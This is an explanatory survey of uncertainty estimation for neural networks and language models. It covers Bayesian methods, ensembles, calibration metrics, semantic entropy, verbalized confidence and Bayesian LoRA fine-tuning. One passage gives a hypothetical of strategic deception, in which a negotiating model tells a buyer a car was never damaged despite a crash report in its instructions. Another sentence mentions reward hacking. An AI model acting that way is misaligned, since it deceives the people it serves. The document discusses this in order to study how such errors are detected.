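# Uncertainty Research for Language Models: Semantic Entropy, Verbalized Confidence and Hallucination Detection

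## Why uncertainty in neural networks was considered a safety problem

Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that tries to measure how likely each prediction is to be wrong. From about 2022, much of this work shifted to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Many of the researchers who made this shift had previously worked on image classifiers and driving systems, and had justified that work partly on safety grounds. They argued that a system that can detect when it may be wrong can hold back, or hand over to a human, before it does harm. This safety rationale starts from the way neural networks produce probabilities.

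### How a classifier arrives at a probability

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers, the weights. Training nudges the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, ends by computing one raw score for each class. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

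p(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Suppose the classes are beagle, collie and poodle. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%.

Yarin Gal (2016), in *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, the opening chapter of his doctoral thesis, imagines a website that names a dog's breed from a photo, and asks what it should return when somebody uploads a cat. Softmax has no option for "none of these", because the probabilities have to add up to 100% across the breeds. They also depend only on the differences between scores. If "beagle" scores 5 and two other breeds score 1 and 0, "beagle" gets 98%. It also gets 98% with scores of −3, −7 and −8, even if those low scores mean that the network found little trace of any breed.

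Neural networks can also be overconfident on familiar inputs. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Andrew Gordon Wilson (2019) cites earlier measurements in which the top probability from a conventionally trained image network was well above the network's accuracy. He attributes this to the training procedure, which selects one setting of the weights as if a finite dataset had determined it completely, and ignores the many other settings that fit the data about as well but would give different answers on new inputs.

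### A distribution over weights

Bayesian deep learning keeps those other settings. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, and updates it on the training data to get a posterior, which favours the settings that explain the data well. A prediction is then an average over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input, y the answer, w the weights and D the training data. The prediction is an average over every setting of the weights, with each setting counted in proportion to how probable it is given the data. Conventional training is the special case in which only one setting counts.

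Suppose three plausible networks classify the photo of the cat by dog breed. The first gives beagle 90% and collie and poodle 5% each. The second gives collie 90%, and the third gives poodle 90%, with the rest again split evenly. Each network is confident on its own, but averaging their predictions gives each breed a probability of one third. That is about as uncertain as the prediction should be, since the cat is none of these breeds.

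Entropy measures this spread. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, measured in bits, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. Each of the three networks has an entropy of 0.57 bits, while their average has 1.58, the maximum for three classes. The difference of about one bit comes entirely from disagreement among the networks. It measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced with more data. If the networks are shown a photo of a real dog so blurred that all three return one third for each breed, their average again has an entropy of 1.58 bits, but none of it is epistemic because the networks agree. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the question or the data and which more training photos would not remove. Gal notes that a better measurement (here, a better camera) can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty.

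Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a modern network, which may have tens of millions of weights or far more, so researchers have relied on approximations. Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed a popular one, Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on. Their method runs the same photo through the network, say, fifty times, with a different random selection of units switched off each time, then uses the average as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. They interpret each random selection as a draw from an approximate posterior over the weights. The method was attractive because many networks had already been trained with dropout and needed no retraining.

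*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed a non-Bayesian alternative. The method trains several copies of the same network, five by default, and averages their predicted probabilities. Each copy trains on the whole dataset, but with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order. Giving each copy its own random resample of the data, a standard technique with other kinds of model, made results worse; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The training objective should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. The usual classification loss already qualifies. Optionally, the networks can also train on slightly perturbed inputs chosen to raise their error, which smooths the predictions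 around each example.

The resulting uncertainty estimates were at least as good as those of approximate Bayesian networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also doubted the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. They argued that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data, and a dropout rate not tuned on the data does not.

### Judging a confidence score

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% and gets 60 right, the gaps are 20 points and zero, and the error is 10 points. Ovadia, Nado and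 colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out a weakness of such measures. A model that returns the overall base rate for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help distinguish one input from another. Similarly, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but gives no indication of which days are more likely to be wet.

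AUROC instead measures ranking, as the probability that a score marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have doubt scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every confidence it reports lies between 98% and 99%. Good ranking and a well-chosen threshold may be enough for a system that only has to decide which cases to pass to a person. But a doctor who weighs a machine's 80% confidence against other evidence needs such answers to be right about 80% of the time.

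### The safety rationale as its authors put it

On the web page for his thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal listed its discussion of AI safety among the most notable new parts. In one example, a system that reads MRI scans is given a scan with a structure unlike anything in its training data and makes an unreasonable suggestion, which biases the physician. If the system also reported a confidence value, the physician could tell when it was "essentially guessing at random". Another example is the first fatal crash of an assisted-driving system, which failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from a bright sky. Gal suggested that a vision component able to register its own uncertainty could alert the driver to take the wheel. For critical infrastructure and high-frequency trading, he proposed treating uncertain outputs as special cases and sending them to a human or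 to a slower, more elaborate model.

Gal knew that this was an unusual use of the phrase "AI safety". He wrote that most work under that name concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and may find ways to collect the reward without doing the task. His example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Gal was writing about cases where a trained model maps an input to the wrong output and somebody gets hurt. Ovadia and colleagues, who also study uncertainty, nevertheless cite the 2016 paper to support the claim that safe deployment requires robustness to distribution shift, where the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it was trained on.

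*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) gave the fullest version of the argument a year after the thesis. It describes driving software as a pipeline in which perception components label sensor data, prediction components predict how other road users will move, and decision components steer and brake. If perception passes on a hard label, the later stages inherit its mistakes with no warning. The paper therefore argues that every component should output a probability distribution and accept one as input. In its example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the vehicle's path at a junction, and perception misses the flashing indicator. With hard labels, the later stages receive no sign that the car might turn. Perception may make the same mistake when it outputs probabilities, but it still passes on some chance that the indicator is on. The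 prediction stage uses this to compute a chance that the other car will block the road, and the decision stage avoids the crash.

The junction example is a thought experiment, and McAllister and colleagues report no drive in which passing uncertainty between components prevented a failure. They knew of no research on prediction components that take uncertain inputs. The obvious method, passing along a set of samples, was of limited use in real time. Existing approximations could also underestimate the variance, making a system dangerously overconfident. They preferred Bayesian methods to ensembles because uncertainties from ensembles do not necessarily combine in a meaningful way along a pipeline. They left open whether effort is better spent on improving the uncertainty estimate or on improving the model, since a vision system that reliably tells trailers from sky has less need to warn of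 its uncertainty.

### Why uptake stayed limited

Ovadia and colleagues, at Google and DeepMind, ran what they believed was the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then degraded the test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. They compared methods including ordinary single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference, a more explicitly Bayesian method that fits a simple distribution to the weights. They also tested temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's scores until its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out data.

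Accuracy and calibration fell as the corruption grew. The methods had similarly low calibration error under mild corruption, but the ensembles did best under stronger corruption. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit. The benefit did not come from size alone, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or heavy corruption. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on familiar images but lost it as the images changed, so good calibration in the laboratory is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated in use.

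A smaller experiment on handwritten digits complicates the ranking. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on normal test images but held up best when the experimenters rotated or shifted the digits heavily. When they fed the digit classifiers images from a different dataset, containing no digits, most methods gave confident, low-entropy answers. Uncertainty estimates were meant to catch this kind of input, like the cat photo on the dog-breed site. Ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 did better on a similar check, where their entropy stayed high on unrelated images.

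Wilson saw the success of ensembles as support for the Bayesian approach. He argued that networks trained from different starting points end up in different regions of good weights, so averaging their predictions approximates the Bayesian integral better than methods that explore around a single solution. He also noted that an ensemble requires training from scratch several times, and that single-solution methods might perform better with the same compute. For safety, the extra compute matters more than whether ensembles count as Bayesian. Training five networks instead of one is tolerable for a digit classifier but close to unthinkable for the largest language models.

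By early 2022, some researchers working on uncertainty in neural networks no longer believed it would help with AI safety. In *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 January, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) wrote that he had started a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning for the sake of AI safety but now thought a connection between the two was unlikely. Very large networks looked to him like the route to transformative AI, and making them Bayesian took a lot of compute and gave mediocre uncertainty estimates. He added that Bayesian versions of new systems arrived years late, and that even an estimate showing that an advanced system had the wrong goals would not correct them.

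Mark van der Wilk, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on autonomous vehicles, replied the same day and agreed that Bayesian inference did not seem very useful at present. He said that it worked passably, but that non-Bayesian methods matched it on benchmarks and "current approximate Bayesian training tools don't work very well", though he noted that some colleagues disagreed. He added that researchers had been applying it where data were plentiful and uncertainty mattered least. Although the thread was about safety, he was discussing Bayesian inference in general, and he did not conclude that people should abandon it. He expected it to give deep learning new abilities in the long run, beyond estimating uncertainty. Sebastian Farquhar, who had entered the field for the same reason as Hobbhahn, shared the doubts about its value for long-term safety. He still thought the original motivation was real,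 because many ways for advanced AI to fail involve mistaken generalization. Another commenter objected to Hobbhahn's last point because one class of proposals for avoiding catastrophic errors relies on confidence thresholds.

The diagnosis had changed little by November 2024, when van der Wilk and Ghahramani helped to organise a seminar on the subject at Dagstuhl in Germany. In the seminar report, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, Fortuin, Khan and colleagues concede that Bayesian deep learning often underdelivers, and list computationally demanding approximations, poor priors and a lack of suitable benchmarks among the causes. Participants still counted uncertainty estimates among the method's main benefits, but acknowledged that other methods can sometimes provide them.

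### What changes with a language model

A language model is a classifier run repeatedly. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, softmax assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 70% and "Sydney" 20%. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but that product is only the probability of one particular wording. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" make the same claim and split the probability between them. Semantic entropy was designed to address this problem by measuring the spread over the meanings of sampled answers.

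Language models can also be wrong in more ways than image classifiers. People use "hallucination" for any fluent output that is false or unsupported, whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal to anyone who wants to be warned about such errors.

A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the birth year of an obscure botanist might answer 1871, then 1884 and 1902 when asked again with different random seeds. A systematic error is wrong but stable. A model whose training text repeated the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains may repeat it every time. In strategic deception, the model represents the truth correctly but produces a falsehood in pursuit of a goal. For example, a model negotiating the sale of a car might tell the buyer that the car has never been damaged, even though the crash report is in the model's instructions.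 Asking the same question several times exposes confabulations because the answers vary, but it is much less effective at detecting systematic errors and strategic deception because the answers agree.

### Three tests of the safety rationale

A system can be relied on to hold back before it does harm only if several steps work in sequence, and a method can succeed at one step but fail at the next.

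A confidence score is most useful on inputs unlike the training data. Experiments by Ovadia and colleagues showed that good results on familiar data do not guarantee that a score will be reliable on these inputs. For a language model, an unfamiliar input may be a new subject, a new language or a task longer than any in its training.

Uncertainty estimates may not catch the most dangerous errors. Gal's radiology system and the driving software of McAllister and colleagues make unintentional errors, and the hope is that measurable uncertainty accompanies them. People differ on which errors are the most dangerous. For a hospital, it may be a confident, systematic error about a dose. In a later overview, *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety*, Hobbhahn put deception by advanced systems among the biggest long-run risks and thought that Bayesian methods had little to offer against it. A signal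 that detects only confabulations could be very useful and still miss both systematic errors and deception.

An uncertainty score can protect people only if a rule connects it to an action, such as declining to answer, asking a person or halting a task. The rule must also leave the system useful. McAllister and colleagues observed that a car built only to minimise the chance of a collision would never move. Similarly, a language model could avoid all errors by declining every question.

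## Which research groups moved to language models, and what they brought

Researchers applied Bayesian methods to generated text before chatbots became popular. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), Malinin, at the technology company Yandex, and Gales, at Cambridge, studied machine translation and speech recognition. They cited the usual safety reasons for estimating uncertainty and noted that most research had covered simpler tasks such as image classification. They kept the whole Bayesian approach, including ensembles and the separation of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, both of which most later work on large language models dropped.

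### Ensembles for whole sentences

The one bit of disagreement in the dog-breed example is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. For an ensemble of M networks, with H for entropy, the formula is:

I = H[ (1/M) Σ_m p(y | x, w_m) ] − (1/M) Σ_m H[ p(y | x, w_m) ]

Malinin and Gales wanted the same measure for a translated sentence, but calculating the exact entropy requires the probability of every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^44 sequences of ten tokens. They therefore estimated uncertainty from a small set of likely translations.

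Estimating mutual information accurately also requires separate samples from each network, so they introduced a related measure, reverse mutual information, that uses only the translations the ensemble already produces. For each translation, they divide the ensemble's probability by each network's own probability, take the logarithms and average them. If two networks give a translation probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the ensemble's probability is 0.2, and the logarithms are −0.41 and 0.69, which average 0.14. If the networks agree and both give 0.2, the average is zero.

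Since at least 2000, speech researchers had instead trained separate error detectors on labelled transcripts. Malinin and Gales objected that this requires labelling every token right or wrong, which works poorly for translation because a correct translation can put the words in a different order. Such a detector also can't distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge from those caused by ambiguous input. An ensemble can make this distinction, but it requires training and running several networks.

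### Why ensembles did not carry over

The largest attempt to keep using ensembles was *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, July 2022), from a Google team with five members from Oxford, including Gal. The team extended pretrained image and text models and tested them on 40 datasets. Their stated goal was "reliability", which covered uncertainty, robustness to new conditions and quick adaptation to new data. They listed safety among several related terms.

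They used BatchEnsemble for both kinds of model. It is a substitute for a full ensemble that uses less computing power and memory, because the members share most of their weights and each adds only a small set of its own. On two of the three text tasks, BatchEnsemble did better than a full ensemble, with or without a new final layer that raises uncertainty on inputs far from the training data. Monte Carlo dropout did best on the third task, detecting toxic comments.

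*Plex* also gave developers a reason not to train full ensembles. Each step up in model size took about four times as much compute, roughly as much as an ensemble of four, and the single larger model tended to do better than the ensemble on both ImageNet accuracy and an aggregate reliability score. In the calibration tests on text, however, the choice of uncertainty method mattered more than size, and the medium-sized model with the changes did better on average than the large model without them.

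The largest text model in *Plex* had about 880 million parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, had 175 billion, about 200 times as many. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) thought that an ensemble would probably improve their results, but called the cost of training several independent models "often prohibitive".

Another obstacle was that companies offered many of the most capable models only through an interface that accepts and returns text, so outsiders could not retrain them, switch off units for Monte Carlo dropout or inspect their activations. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) at Google ran into this problem when they tested OpenAI's models for *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*. They could not compute all their scores for GPT-3 because the interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely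 tokens. It returned none for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they left those models out. Gal's group, OATML, later got around the restriction with a variant of its method that needs no token probabilities, which it describes in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post about its 2024 paper in *Nature*.

Free text caused a different kind of difficulty, because two chatbot answers with no words in common may both be right. The text tasks in *Plex* still had fixed answers: whether a comment was toxic, whether one sentence followed from another, and which of about 260 intents a customer's request belonged to.

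The groups that moved to language models solved this by turning free text back into a classification problem. Kuhn and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning and treated each group as a class. Ren and colleagues (2023) had the model write four answers, then presented them as options in a multiple-choice question, along with "None of the above". They also asked the model whether a single answer was correct. Andrew Gordon Wilson's group at New York University used two classes, correct and incorrect.

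### What each group kept

The Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML), which Gal leads, kept entropy as its measure of uncertainty but stopped comparing different networks. Kuhn and colleagues instead sampled several answers from one unmodified model. They wrote that mutual information can be useful but is hard to estimate for very large models and needs special methods and extra compute. They did not use it because they wanted a method that would work on existing models without changing them. One of their baselines was a single-model version of the entropy that Malinin and Gales had computed with an ensemble.

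With only one model, it is harder to tell what kind of uncertainty the entropy reflects. If a model asked for a prime number below ten answers 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often, the entropy is two bits even though all four answers are correct. The entropy is also two bits if a model gives four different birth years for a botanist equally often, though at most one can be correct. Samples from one model show the same even spread in both cases, but an ensemble could separate them if its members all spread their answers over the same four primes but each gave a different birth year most often. The problem is smaller on the question-answering datasets that Kuhn and colleagues used, where most questions have one accepted answer, but chatbot users often ask questions with several good answers.

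At Google, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, a co-author of the original deep ensembles paper, gave up more of the old methods with each paper. Two months after *Plex*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied summarization and translation without an ensemble in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They still asked whether an input resembles the training data, as earlier work had done for images. In one case, a model trained to summarize BBC articles returned "All images are copyrighted" as the summary when given CNN articles.

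To detect unfamiliar articles, they averaged the network's final-layer activations over a text, measured how far this average lay from those of the training texts, and subtracted how far it lay from those of a broad sample of web text. On the summaries, this score separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.96. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own output on average, scored 0.42, worse than chance. In the translation experiment, none of their scores worked on legal texts, where the best AUROC was 0.51. They suggested that the legal texts shared too much vocabulary with the training data.

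Ren and colleagues called the next step "selective generation", after "selective prediction", the established term for a classifier giving no answer when its confidence is low. The model writes a summary only when the summary is likely to be good, and they presented this as a way to deploy language models more safely.

A year later, in December 2023, Ren and colleagues explained that the method no longer suited large language models, because their training data are too extensive to describe statistically and extracting activations from a finished product takes a lot of engineering. They used the model's judgement of its own answers instead. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probability of the answer's wording gave an AUROC of 0.40 for Google's PaLM 2, and their best self-evaluation score gave 0.75. For GPT-3 the AUROC rose only from 0.41 to 0.52, barely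 better than chance, although they could not test the version that worked best on PaLM 2 through GPT-3's interface.

Wilson's group moved furthest from its earlier position. In 2019 Wilson had blamed overconfidence on relying on a single setting of the weights. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, with Wilson as last author, no longer averaged over possible weights. They trained one network on graded answers to predict whether an answer was correct. They kept the standard measures of calibration and ranking, and tested the estimates on unfamiliar kinds of question. Like the earlier speech researchers, they trained on labels, but with one grade per answer instead of one per token.

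Kapoor and colleagues also rejected repeated sampling, calling it potentially "prohibitively expensive". With ten samples per question, a second model may have to compare up to 45 pairs of answers. OATML put the total at roughly ten times the compute of a plain answer, but think the extra reliability is often worth it. Both positions are reasonable for different uses, since using ten times the compute is easy to accept for an occasional legal question but much harder for every message in a free chatbot.

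| Group | Earlier work | Early papers on text or language models | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malinin (Yandex) and Gales (Cambridge) | Single networks that imitate an ensemble | Malinin and Gales, 2020 | Ensembles and mutual information | Very little; their work came before the shift |
| Google (Lakshminarayanan, Ren, Tran, Snoek) | Deep ensembles; tests under distribution shift | Tran and colleagues, 2022; Ren and colleagues, 2022 | Cheap ensembles in *Plex*; later, detection of unfamiliar inputs and abstention | Full ensembles, then all ensembles, then the use of activations |
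| Oxford (Gal, Farquhar) | Monte Carlo dropout; Bayesian benchmarks | Kuhn and colleagues, 2023 | Entropy over sampled outputs; no need for labels | Multiple networks and mutual information |
| New York University (Wilson) | Averaging over settings of the weights | Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | Calibration and tests on unfamiliar questions | Averaging over weights; repeated sampling |

The rows for Oxford and Google overlap. A list of 2021 conference papers from OxCSML (2021), a machine learning group in Oxford's statistics department, includes a Bayesian deep learning benchmark on scans for diabetic eye disease. Six of the benchmark's nine authors, including Gal and Dustin Tran, also worked on *Plex*, which used the same benchmark. Only two *Plex* authors, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, are also on the two papers about selective generation. "The Google group" is therefore a loose label for a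 large collaboration.

### Researchers who came from elsewhere

Some of the most influential ideas came from researchers outside Bayesian deep learning. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state a confidence with each answer. Their paper, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, appeared in May 2022, two months before *Plex*. Lin and Evans were at Oxford and Hilton was at OpenAI. They were studying honesty, which they defined as a model's ability to communicate everything it represents internally without misrepresenting it. They argued that honesty helps with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, because an honest model with bad goals could reveal those goals.

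Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, followed in July 2022 with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They asked models to judge their own answers and introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct. They too hoped their results would help train more honest models.

The two communities soon borrowed from each other. Lin and colleagues followed Ovadia and colleagues in testing calibration under distribution shift. Kuhn and colleagues used P(True) as a baseline, and Ren and colleagues used a similar self-evaluation score in 2023. Kapoor and colleagues adopted question formats from both papers. By 2024, the researchers who had moved from Bayesian deep learning were using both their own signals and those that alignment researchers had proposed.

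Researchers in natural language processing had also been working on uncertainty. Malinin and Gales mention several groups that had tried Monte Carlo dropout in machine translation by 2020. In *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, a 2024 thesis from the IT University of Copenhagen, Ulmer began with classifiers for Danish, English and Finnish text and ended with a method that estimates a closed language model's confidence from its input and output alone. The thesis covers ambiguity and vagueness in language as well as Bayesian networks.

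### What happened to the workshops

Workshops offer some evidence of how the field reorganized. The *Bayesian Deep Learning* workshop at NeurIPS began in 2016. Its organizers described a revival of methods from the 1990s that had been forgotten, partly because the tools did not scale to large datasets. In 2019, the organizers of the workshop's fourth edition cited three successful years.

The organizers of the December 2021 NeurIPS workshop were less confident. They wrote that the field faced an "evaluation crisis" because most papers tested their uncertainty estimates only on MNIST and CIFAR, small collections of handwritten digits and everyday images. They still argued that responsible deployment requires knowing when a model's predictions are uncertain. It is unclear whether the workshop series ended after that edition or, if so, why. Bayesian researchers continued to meet, including at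 the Dagstuhl seminar in November 2024.

The first workshop on uncertainty-aware natural language processing, UncertaiNLP, took place in Malta on 22 March 2024. It was run by different people from the 2021 Bayesian workshop. The nine editors of ACL's *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP (UncertaiNLP 2024)* (2024) included Ulmer but none of the nine organizers of the earlier workshop.

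Their starting point was also different. The organizers of the 2021 workshop on uncertainty and robustness at ICML, another large machine learning conference, started with a digit classifier that is confident when shown photos of cats, and with self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis. The organizers of ACL's *Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP (UncertaiNLP 2024)* (2024) started their introduction with the ambiguity of human language and criticised the assumption that a system must always resolve it.

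The new *Workshop on Uncertainty-Aware NLP (UncertaiNLP)* grew from 14 papers in 2024 to 28 in 2025, according to its page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language research. In the preface to the ACL (2025) proceedings, the editors also mention applications where failure would be serious and users need reliable confidence estimates. This is close to the original safety rationale, though the editors reached it from the study of language.

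### Careers and motives

Five of the nine organizers of the 2021 Bayesian workshop later co-authored at least one of the papers in the table: Gal, Ghahramani and Kevin Murphy on *Plex*, Gal and Farquhar on *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Wilson on the 2024 paper from New York University. Prominent people in Bayesian deep learning therefore worked on language models, but the author lists don't show whether they abandoned their earlier subject or why they took up the new one.

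The papers state some motives. Kuhn and colleagues wanted to know when people can trust a model's answers, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Gal's thesis had used as an example of a different kind of safety research. Ren and colleagues wanted safer deployment. Kapoor and colleagues began with the example of a patient who asks a chatbot about abnormal hormone results and could be harmed by acting on a confident wrong answer. Researchers also recorded their reasons for dropping particular methods, mostly that the methods took too much computation or required access to the models that the researchers lacked.

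Disappointment with Bayesian deep learning may also have motivated the move, but this is an inference. Farquhar said in January 2022 that he shared some of the doubts about the field's value for long-term safety, and he co-wrote *Semantic Uncertainty* the next year. He may have changed his mind about the most useful way to work on safety, or he may just as plausibly have been applying familiar tools to a new and important kind of model.

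The move to language models began before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The papers by Lin and colleagues and Kadavath and colleagues, *Plex*, and the first paper on selective generation had already appeared. Excitement around ChatGPT may account for much of the growth after 2022.

In 2021, the biography for Gal's talk *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Deep Learning* described him as the leader of OATML, with a doctorate from Cambridge. By the time the *Nature* paper appeared in 2024, he was also Director of Research at the UK government's AI Safety Institute. The University of Oxford, in *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, presented the post as building on his group's expertise in robust and reliable models. Oxford is his employer, and its description doesn't establish how much the uncertainty research itself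 influenced the appointment.

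## What became of the distribution over weights

Most of the groups that moved to language models stopped averaging over weights. Other researchers kept the distribution but applied it to far fewer weights. Even for a small language model with 7 billion weights, a useful posterior over all of them takes a great deal of computation. However, people often adapt a finished model to a narrower task by training a few million extra weights on a small dataset, and a posterior over those is practical to compute.

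Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, gave several reasons to concentrate on this stage, known as fine-tuning. Large pretrained models seem reasonably well calibrated, but fine-tuning tends to make them overconfident. Fine-tuning datasets are also much smaller, so they leave more uncertainty about which weights are right. Fine-tuning also takes much less compute than pretraining, so the extra computation a Bayesian method needs is more manageable.

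### A posterior over a small adapter

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

h = W₀a + BAa

Here a is the input to the layer and h its output. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many. Yang and colleagues added these adapters to some of the matrices in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, which left about 6 million weights to train.

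Their method, Laplace-LoRA, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and then fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) around the trained weights. The width of the Gaussian depends on how sharply the posterior is peaked. If the logarithm of the posterior falls by 2 when a weight moves one unit from its best value, the Gaussian for that weight has a standard deviation of 0.5. If it falls by only 0.125, the standard deviation is 2, because the data say less about what the weight should be. For all the adapter weights θ together, the approximation is:

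p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ_MAP, Σ), with Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

θ_MAP stands for the trained weights, and F, the Fisher information, estimates the curvature around them. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the prior pulls weights towards zero. F has a row and a column for every weight, so 6 million weights would require 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues therefore handle each layer separately and approximate its part of F with two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from its gradients. One of these would still be about as large as W₀, so they compress it as well.

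To make a prediction, they treat the model's scores as a linear function of the adapter weights near θ_MAP. The Gaussian over weights then becomes a Gaussian over scores:

f(x) ~ N(f_MAP(x), J Σ Jᵀ)

J records how much each score changes when each weight changes. The method draws many sets of scores, applies softmax to each and averages the probabilities. If the fine-tuned model scores answer A four points above answer B, softmax gives A 98%. Three draws with gaps of 0, 4 and 8 points would give A probabilities of 50%, 98% and nearly 100%, which average 83%, so the model still chooses A but with less confidence.

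### How much calibration improves

Yang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of multiple-choice or true/false questions, with between 640 and about 9,400 training examples. On the smallest, Winogrande-small, the method cut the expected calibration error from 31.2 points to 2.1 while accuracy stayed at about 67%. Monte Carlo dropout lowered the error only to 29.4, and an ensemble of three adapters lowered it to 24.7.

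Negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p for the correct answer, heavily penalises confident mistakes. On Winogrande-small, ordinary fine-tuning scored 3.15 and Laplace-LoRA scored 0.60. Each question has two options, so always giving both 50% would score 0.69. The fine-tuned model chose the right answer two times out of three, but its probabilities scored much worse than that baseline.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, objected to fitting the distribution only after training had fixed its centre. BLoB learns the centre and the width together. It gives every entry of A its own Gaussian, with mean M and standard deviation Ω, and minimises this objective:

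−E_q[ log p(D | A, B) ] + KL[ q(A) ‖ p(A) ]

The first term rewards adapters drawn from the distribution q for fitting the data. The second penalizes q for being far from the prior, which stops the Gaussians from shrinking to single points. At each training step, BLoB draws random noise, adds it to A in proportion to Ω, and adjusts M, Ω and B to reduce the objective. B has no distribution because LoRA starts it at zero so that the adapter initially changes nothing, and noise in B would disturb the model before the adapter had learned anything.

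To answer a question, BLoB draws ten versions of A and averages their predictions. On Winogrande-small, this lowered the calibration error from 29.8 to 9.4. Using only the mean of the distribution gave 20.6, so about half the improvement came from training with noise and the rest from averaging.

The table gives the expected calibration error on all six tasks, in percentage points. The results from Yang and colleagues come from a second experiment, in which they set aside a fifth of the training data. This allowed a comparison with temperature scaling, which needs held-out data.

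| Source | Method | Winogrande-small | Winogrande-medium | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Ordinary LoRA | 30.8 | 24.9 | 26.1 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Laplace-LoRA | 7.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Ordinary LoRA | 29.8 | 20.6 | 29.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
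| Wang and colleagues | Laplace-LoRA | 4.2 | 7.4 | 16.3 | 33.3 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | BLoB | 9.4 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

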